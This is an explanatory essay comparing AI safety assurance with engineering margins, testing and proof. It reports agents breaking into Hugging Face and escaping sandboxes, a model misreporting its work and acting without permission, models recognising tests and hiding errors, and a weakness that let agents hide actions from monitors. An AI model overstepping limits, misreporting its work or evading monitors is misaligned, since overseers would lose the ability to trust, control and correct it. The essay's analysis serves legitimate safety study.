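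Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the original inputs. The function inside each unit, max(x, 0), is still difficult to handle because its graph bends at zero. If a unit's sum could be anything from −1 to 3, the verifier can replace the bent graph with a region bounded by straight lines, which is fast but inexact. Or it can consider sums above and below zero separately, since the function is exactly straight in each case. Splitting a unit this way can double the number of cases, so one ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it quickly would prove that P equals NP. Most verifiers therefore try the fast method first and split cases only where they need to.

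Rules for ACAS Xu were easy to write because its five inputs are physical quantities. Nobody can write a formula that separates photographs of cows from all other photographs, so for image classifiers researchers usually settle for local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they would all look the same to a person, and each new photograph needs its own proof.

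Neural network verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024.

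One of the largest networks on the competition's list is VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million weights. Verifiers have proved local robustness for some images on it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated robustness limits for a network with over a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, and they built it to measure how much memory the calculation takes. They also completed a proof for a deeper network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. For comparison, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights.

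Proofs about networks also rest on assumptions about the computer. Verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its numbers. In earlier competitions the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as right. The organisers tightened the check in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues admit that results in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

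Besides their size, language models are hard to prove things about because they rely on attention layers, which calculate how much each word should influence the others. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers that always reach a definite answer scale poorly to such layers. The paper certifies how attention behaves near a given input, but only in artificial networks of up to four layers, and it tests one use of the certificates on a model with 1,218 weights. Ladner and colleagues conclude that deep-learning systems "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior".

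### A claim that certification is impossible

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that the obstacle for very general AI is permanent. The central argument uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a forbidden word. For any program, we could write a second one that runs the first with its output hidden and prints the forbidden word if the first finishes. Checking the second program would then show whether the first finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

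Gumbau Mezquita applies the same reasoning to an AI that rewrites its own code. Even if people have certified the current version, no general method can decide whether the next one will still be safe. On this argument, having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need certifying too.

The theorem is sound, but it concerns a checker that must work for every program. It does not prevent people from proving one particular program correct, as the seL4 team did, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could certify one fixed system at one moment. A network with fixed weights and a limit on answer length always finishes, so checking it is logically possible but would take an enormous amount of computation. The paper's strongest consequences are for systems that keep changing themselves. It is a single-author preprint, and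 Gumbau Mezquita used the AI models Gemini and Claude to help structure and edit it.

### Margins

Bridge engineers compare strength with load in the same unit. The nearest equivalent for a neural network comes from proofs about image classifiers. If a verifier shows that a classifier's answer cannot change while every pixel stays within 3% of its value, and camera noise shifts pixels by at most 1%, the classifier has something like a safety factor of 3. But that figure holds for only one image and one kind of disturbance, so it doesn't cover snow on a road sign, which changes some pixels completely.

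For chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser), nobody has measured strength and load on the same scale. Developers have recently begun to propose a measure of load. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

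OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Suppose a model had assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces that actually came next. Its perplexity is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

so it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

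Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would be like knowing only the load on a bridge. The strength of the safeguards would still be unmeasured, and it may change as the model becomes more capable, whereas a girder does not weaken when the trucks get heavier. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow, so it wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

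### Tests that a model can recognise

Most of the evidence about large models comes from tests, which developers call evaluations. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, listed twelve companies that had published policies on how they evaluate models for severe risks. The policies are voluntary, though sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to write one, and four more did so later.

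These tests can change what a company does. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its best model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

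A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one because of the problem of relevance, which engineers also met when testing jet engines with birds. Networks with equal scores can behave differently on new inputs, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard tests cannot supply assurance for general systems in wide use. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

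If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, testing will underestimate how often it does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does something harmful in one real task out of 1,000, but recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see harm in one task out of 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. If the agent recognises every test, they will see no harm at all, and the upper bound they get from the 3/n rule will keep falling as they run more tests, even though the true rate stays the same.

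Engineered products have misled testers too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned the exhaust controls fully on only during them. Someone had to write that software, and investigators could find it in the code, but a neural network can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone programming it to.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 in which OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further work.

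### Service history and the turnover of models

Chatbots collect service history far faster than airliners. Suppose their combined weekly users, who number more than a billion, all used the same model and had ten conversations a week each. After seven weeks they would have had 70 billion conversations. If none had ended in some particular disaster, the 3/n rule would support a claim of less than one such disaster in 23 billion conversations, a far lower rate than testers could establish before release.

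According to the research group Epoch AI, the median time between changes of the leading model was seven weeks, while airliner types stay in service for decades. People do not stop using a model as soon as it loses the lead, but the latest and most capable models always have the shortest track records, and their failures could do the most damage. OpenAI had a candidate to replace GPT-6 Astra within a month of that model's release.

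Airline regulators can judge a new aircraft by its predecessors' record because aircraft designs are stable, but AI developers cannot safely judge a new model this way. GPT-6.1 Astra's name suggests a small update, yet it did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within its permitted task.

The ways people use models also change, and billions of conversations about recipes and homework give little evidence about an agent that works alone for hours with access to a company's computers. Bad advice leaves no wreckage as a plane crash does, so people may not notice many of the failures. The company that runs the model holds most of the records of what happened.

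### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately barred its most advanced models from any task in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It let such tasks resume one at a time as it checked them.

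In August, OpenAI set out further changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. It isolated untrusted programs more strictly and designed its network so that one compromised part should not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet.

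Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at or above a certain level of capability. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

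The new barriers partly failed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. It has also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

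By November OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the lesson of July was that sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off part of a computer) is not enough by itself. The company now relies on several layers, including sandboxes, monitors and the model's own training, so that one can fail without causing harm. As with an aircraft's hydraulics, this works only to the extent that the layers fail independently. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models and the models they watch come from similar training, they may share blind spots.

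OpenAI also uses smaller incidents the way airlines use close calls. In July 2026 it described recreating situations in which a model working on long tasks had misbehaved inside the company, and rerunning them with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. Such a replay can show that a fix works against known failures, but it is weaker evidence about new ones, and OpenAI was evaluating its own fix.

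### Surviving attack

Published defences against misuse of AI models have often failed when determined testers tried to get round them. No leading AI model stays unchanged long enough to build a record like that of AES.

Companies have also started to attack their own containment systems. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should not be able to contact. During the autumn pause, the models found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Programmers had fixed the flaw's root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version.

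METR and Redwood Research, another outside AI safety organisation, found several more weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October.

### Certifying the learned parts of aircraft

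Aviation regulators have begun to write rules for networks in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025 and allowed three months for comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works with a person as a team (Level 2). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the framework is general, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit it into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

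EASA is partly responding to the European Union's AI Act, and it bases the work on its earlier paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Under the standard for airborne software, programmers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which they cannot do for a network's weights. EASA's approach is to apply similar discipline to the data and the training process.

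A manufacturer that wants a network to spot runways in camera images first has to describe the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the range of heights, angles, light and weather. Then it has to show that its data cover those conditions and test the network on data kept out of training. Finally, it has to check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one it trained.

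The guidance applies to networks whose weights stay fixed after the regulator approves them. It excludes systems that keep learning in service, a case Gumbau Mezquita considers hopeless. A certified network is therefore more like an aircraft part than a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks. The approach still depends on the manufacturer thinking of the right conditions.

### Safety cases

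For the most capable models, companies and governments have borrowed the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In 2024 Anthropic sketched what one might look like for an AI system, while warning that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". It wanted an argument that others could check and that would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

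After its incidents over the summer, OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. The company proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

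As The Indian Express reports, the guidelines ask developers to

- review the training data, so that models do not earn rewards for cheating,
- stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions there,
- attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model that is still in training,
- store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later, and
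- run a live monitor that alerts someone on call and can pause the model automatically.

Like the software standard for airliners, these guidelines are mostly a list of things to do, and doing them all would not produce a failure rate. A regulator could check whether a company had followed the list, but would need other evidence that the list was the right one. OpenAI says it expects the guidelines to change.

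In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in the older field of critical-systems safety at the University of York, find significant limitations in the safety cases that the AI alignment community has produced so far.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal use or release of models. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers released models and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. In November the company announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release.

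## Whether the comparison overstates how formal engineering guarantees are

The argument reconstructed at the start overstates what engineers can guarantee. It claims that designing bridges, aircraft and ciphers from principles they understand lets engineers guarantee such a system before anyone uses it, which is false if taken literally. Engineers use the girder's figure of 2 in 10,000 mainly to compare designs, no test programme could confirm the airliner's figure of one in a billion, and nobody has proved AES secure. Proofs cover a few components, such as the seL4 kernel, but people still have to check the assumptions by other means. Requiring a proof before trusting an AI would therefore set a stricter standard than bridges meet.

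### Proofs and the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the most detailed case of this kind. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a description, but the world may not match the description. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with software responsible for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

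Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would already be selling them. That nobody does is good evidence that they are not practical with today's tools. AI has since made proofs easier to produce, but Dickson thinks it is harder to describe the world accurately and say what counts as harm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs and has about a million users. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for formal verification tools. Skalse and colleagues propose checking an AI's actions against a mathematical model of the world, but Hatfield-Dodds argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to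 show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

The main example in this dispute is a suggestion by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson pointed out that the most advanced simulation of a living cell in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Defenders replied that the proposal was only to prove that the machines could not make certain pathogens.

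*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach of Skalse and colleagues, argues more generally that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, ruling out infection by a virus doesn't require simulating a human body. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Because this check errs on the safe side, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Martinez Suñe likewise objected to Dickson's description of the approach as promising a failure rate of zero, since the safety specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm.

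Bridge engineers already work this way, designing for a load heavier than almost any that will cross instead of predicting which trucks will. But such a limit doesn't protect against dangers it leaves out. Dickson notes, for example, that a check on how viruses enter cells would miss a harmful sequence inserted directly into a cell's DNA. The approach's defenders accept that models can be wrong, and want a monitor that switches to a simpler backup system when the world departs from the model. They also say the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots. So it looks most practical for systems that people already understand fairly well, whereas the worry behind it is mostly about AI systems that they don't.

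### What a certified bridge would prove

Omohundro, who also co-wrote Skalse and colleagues' paper, answered Dickson using the example of bridges. Engineers have equations, tables of material properties and precise rules, and they know roughly where their models stop working. In his view, this gives them much more than a rough approximation. People could write those rules in Lean, the proof language Anthropic used for its lattice papers, and a computer could then check that a design follows them. Anyone could rerun the check, so nobody would have to trust the engineer or AI that designed the bridge.

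A certificate proving that a bridge obeys its design code would be a real improvement, but past collapses suggest it would prevent only some failures. Checking every part against the code would probably have caught the thin gusset plates of the I-35W bridge. It would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose designers had no rule about twisting, or the Francis Scott Key Bridge, whose design code did not mention ships. Trust in the code itself would still come from its calibration and its record.

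Omohundro himself used the Key Bridge as an example, asking how well the owners of the bridge and of the Dali had guarded against a blackout on a ship. Another participant asked how anyone would prove that a ship will not lose power. A proof from basic physics would require an impossibly large calculation, while a proof from a circuit diagram would be trivial because the diagram assumes that power sources never fail. Omohundro replied that people cannot prevent every physical failure but can put accurate limits on its probability and on the damage. Those limits would have to come from data about generators, as they do in a reactor's risk assessment.

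Waiting for a proof can also be the worse choice. In an earlier online debate about proofs in AI safety, one researcher imagined having to say whether 21 flips of a fair coin would produce more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build and reports each flip with a 1% chance of error. Another is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. The imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, while someone who works on the perfect one and guesses if it isn't ready is right only 75% of the time. The example was about choosing research projects in general, but it also applies to assurance, where a decent test now may be more useful than a proof that comes too late.

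The standard set by bridges is margins, tests and records rather than proof, but this doesn't make neural networks safe by comparison. The newest AI models have no measured safety margin and a track record of only a few weeks, and they can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

### Understanding without proof

People who draw the contrast can drop the word "guarantee" and still say that bridge engineers understand their bridges. Without building a 40-metre span, an engineer who has built a 20-metre one knows that the longer span will have four times the bending moment under the same weight per metre, because the formula wL²/8 contains the square of the length. After a collapse, investigators can usually say which part gave way and why, and engineers can strengthen that part elsewhere. Almost none of this is possible for a large neural network, although developers can predict its training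 loss and researchers can occasionally trace one mistake, such as the confusion over 9.11, to values inside it.

It is less clear how far such understanding covers kinds of failure nobody has seen yet. Two researchers argued about this using the example of resonance, in which small pushes at the right frequency build up a large swing. One said that before a bridge had failed through resonance, nobody would have thought to account for it, so any proof of safety would have rested on a false assumption. The other replied that resonance appears in the simplest equations for anything that springs back, and that a proof covering every outside force up to a given size and over a given range of frequencies would have ruled out such a failure even if nobody had thought of resonance.

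The second researcher is right that theory can reveal dangers before they happen, but the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is an awkward example. The force that destroyed it depended on the deck's own twisting, so a proof that covered only forces independent of the bridge's motion would have missed it. Engineers understand enough to make most designs work and to explain most failures afterwards, but not enough to reliably identify new kinds of failure beforehand.

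Cipher designers can explain each step of AES, and they can diagnose a break as precisely as Castryck and Decru did with SIKE. But they cannot calculate how strong a cipher is against methods nobody has found. Airbus's prediction for the A380 wing was within 3%, whereas the published figure for attacking 13 rounds of LEA was too high by a factor of more than 2⁶⁸, if Anthropic's unchecked result is correct.

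People nevertheless trust AES with their bank accounts, and with good reason. So people can trust a system without being able to calculate its strength. They trust ciphers that have survived attack, and could in principle come to trust a neural network in the same way.

The wording of guarantees has caused the same trouble for researchers who certify networks as "provable security" caused for cryptographers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate of robustness does not yet mean that a model is secure. One risk they name is that users will expect too much of "guaranteed" robustness.

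### If safety came from failures

If airliners became safe because investigators studied the ones that crashed, a system that must not fail even once cannot become safe in that way. Anyone who reassures the public that nobody proved bridges safe also has to mention the early ones that collapsed. On this reading, the engineering record strengthens the no-retries argument, because if engineers had been able to guarantee bridges from theory alone, AI developers might have hoped to do the same.

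The worry depends on a failure that nobody can learn from. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties this to the first moment, if one comes, when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, roughly enough power to defeat it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI that would turn down a real chance to seize power, but they cannot safely test this by giving it one. A fake chance is safe, but it may not fool the AI.

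Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, suggests ways to gain experience before the first critical try. Developers can build small-scale versions of the failures they fear, and they can set standards for understanding how a network works inside and check whether they meet them. While an AI is still too weak to do serious harm, they can study whether it behaves well only to deceive its overseers. Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready, because developers constantly train models to do impressive things, and training tends to weed out any that hold back.

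Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 support part of this. The break-in at Hugging Face was survivable and instructive, but the new barriers partly failed in September, so one lesson may not be enough. Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI among the questions they don't settle.

Christiano concedes that people usually solve technical problems because their failures force them to. A bridge company has to keep its bridges from falling down because a fallen bridge is useless. But companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving the problem of controlling AI, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the problem much harder for institutions but only a little harder for science. Airlines can also learn from crashes, but it took regulators and investigators with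 legal powers to make that learning routine.

### When lessons carry over to stronger systems

The remaining question is how much developers can learn about a strong AI from weaker ones. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* hopefully argues that methods only have to carry over from each model to the next. Methods that worked on GPT-5.2 have to work on GPT-5.4, but those that kept GPT-3 under control do not. Christiano likewise expects developers to keep training as abilities gradually increase, so no method would have to work across one big leap. Airliner manufacturers rely on much the same idea when they change each new aircraft as little as they can.

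One commenter on the 2026 post answered that danger need not rise smoothly just because ability does. It might follow max(x, 0), the function inside a network's units. Suppose x is now −50 and rises by one each month. For 50 months the danger is zero, and every model passes its safety tests. Then the danger starts to climb, although x is still rising at the same rate. By the 3/n rule, 50 months without trouble would support a claim that the monthly risk is below 6%, but the rule assumes that the risk stays constant. In the commenter's scenario, several versions of a model seem fairly harmless, and then a slightly better one can fool the tests.

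Engineering has examples on both sides, such as the long span of the George Washington Bridge and the growing ships under the Key Bridge. A small step can also bring a new kind of danger. Steam pumps had been in use for about 70 years when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. A pump needs no brakes, and Cugnot fitted none to his vehicle, which by some accounts ran into a wall.

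A lesson should carry over best when it concerns something that does not change with the model's abilities. A badly configured network connection is a security hole whichever model is running, so fixing it helps with all of them. A finding that a model behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching depends on how well the model can tell who is watching, so it could be worthless for a more capable successor. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that this problem remains even if the AI is honest. Its motives may produce good behaviour in every situation it has met but bad behaviour when its abilities give it new options, much as the pump builders' habits worked until somebody added wheels.

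The speed of change also matters. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* attributes to Christiano the belief that many companies will adopt each advance and use it widely before the next one builds on it. That would leave time to learn, but leading models are now replaced so quickly that there is very little.

Developers could find out how well lessons from one model apply to the next by writing down how they expect each new model to behave before they test it, as Airbus could for a wing. The GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests that OpenAI's training methods did not carry over well even to a modest update, although its tests did, since they revealed the problem before release. Repeated correct forecasts would be better evidence than a run of harmless models, because a harmless model may just be too weak to do harm. But even good forecasts would be weak evidence about a model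 that recognised the tests and changed its behaviour to pass them.

### Systems that look for weak points

One of Omohundro's critics in the discussion raised a deeper objection to certified bridges. The critic wrote that if they were in charge of a bridge and secretly wanted it to collapse, they could easily design one that met every modern rule and still fell down. The rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An engineer who meets an odd case that the code does not cover will usually add some steel. A hostile designer would look for those cases and exploit them, and the bridge would still be certified.

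The coin machine is wrong more often when an enemy chooses its errors than when they happen at random. With a random error rate of 1%, it misreports an average of 0.21 flips in each set of 21 and gives the wrong answer about 3% of the time. An enemy limited to the same error rate can misreport one flip in each of 21% of the sets. About 34% of sets split 11 to 10, and in those a single false report is enough to reverse the result. By saving every error for these sets, the enemy can make the machine wrong 21% of the time, about six times as often.

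Unlike bridges, wind or fatigue cracks, an AI that wanted to get around its safeguards might hold back its errors during testing, and the statistics of ordinary testing would not reveal this. Omohundro agrees that present engineering practice would not hold up against such an opponent, and he demands proof for this reason. Tests cannot show that no weakness exists, but a proof can cover every action open to a stated class of attackers. A program can produce such a proof by splitting the possible attacks into cases, as the verifiers of small neural networks do.

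He mostly wants to apply this to software, computer hardware and cryptography rather than to the AI itself. Other participants thought it reasonable to prove that a program resists attack, but doubted that anyone could prove that it never harms something else. A program might send an ordinary series of requests to a remote database and trigger an unknown bug there. To rule that out, the proof would need a description of every machine on the internet, including its bugs.

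*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* has a partial answer to the hostile designer. If a checker can prove that a proposed solution is correct and that no other solution is, the AI can only supply that solution or refuse. This works for sorting a list but not for designing a bridge, since many designs would satisfy the code. If there were a million, the AI's choice among them could carry about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and a bridge built to one of those designs might collapse. The bridge's owners could narrow the choice by asking for the lightest girder in a standard catalogue that passes the check, which usually leaves a single answer. But this helps less with more open tasks, and people want capable AI mostly for those.

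Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Hand-written programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using neural networks. Restricting AI to giving advice will not help for long either, because someone will write a simple loop that repeatedly asks for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot.

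Ciphers look like a closer comparison than bridges because they face intelligent attackers. The closest match to the cipher is the set of sandboxes, monitors and access controls meant to contain the AI, and the AI is in the position of the cryptanalyst. A record of failed escapes by earlier models therefore has the same weakness as SIKE's eleven years unbroken, because the attackers who failed may not have been the ones who mattered. HAWK also held out only until a new kind of attacker tried to break it.

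Attacks on shortened versions of AES show how much security margin the full cipher has. Developers could similarly test a model's containment by removing layers one at a time and seeing how many the model can get through. The results would be less trustworthy than those for AES, though. Cryptanalysts can become famous by publishing a break, so they have reason to try hard and report success, while a model that wanted to escape would have reason to hold back and hide what it could do.

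### Which versions of the argument survive

The claim that bridges come with guarantees and neural networks do not is wrong, at least if a guarantee means proof. Bridges do not meet the standard of proof, so they are no reason to demand it of AI. People can still want proof because an intelligent opponent defeats the methods that work on bridges. This argument is strongest for software and hardware, where people can write down what they want.

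Engineers clearly understand bridges better than anyone understands a large network. But this supports less than people tend to assume when they make the comparison, since engineers' understanding did not prevent the famous collapses, and cipher designers manage with much less understanding.

The argument that does best never mentions guarantees. It could run as follows:

1. People trust bridges, aircraft and ciphers largely because of spare strength, tests, and long records of failure or attack.
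2. Building up such a record takes time, a design that stays much the same, and failures that people survive.
3. The newest AI models change too quickly to build one.
4. If the first serious failure of a very capable AI cannot be undone, that AI can never build one by failing.
5. Its safety would therefore have to rest on lessons from weaker systems, or on a kind of understanding that nobody has yet.

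This is weaker than the original conclusion that trained networks are unfit for problems that allow no retries. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how far the lessons carry over. They probably carry over quite well to faults in the surrounding software. There is little evidence so far on whether they carry over to the behaviour of a model that can recognise a test, and what exists is somewhat discouraging.
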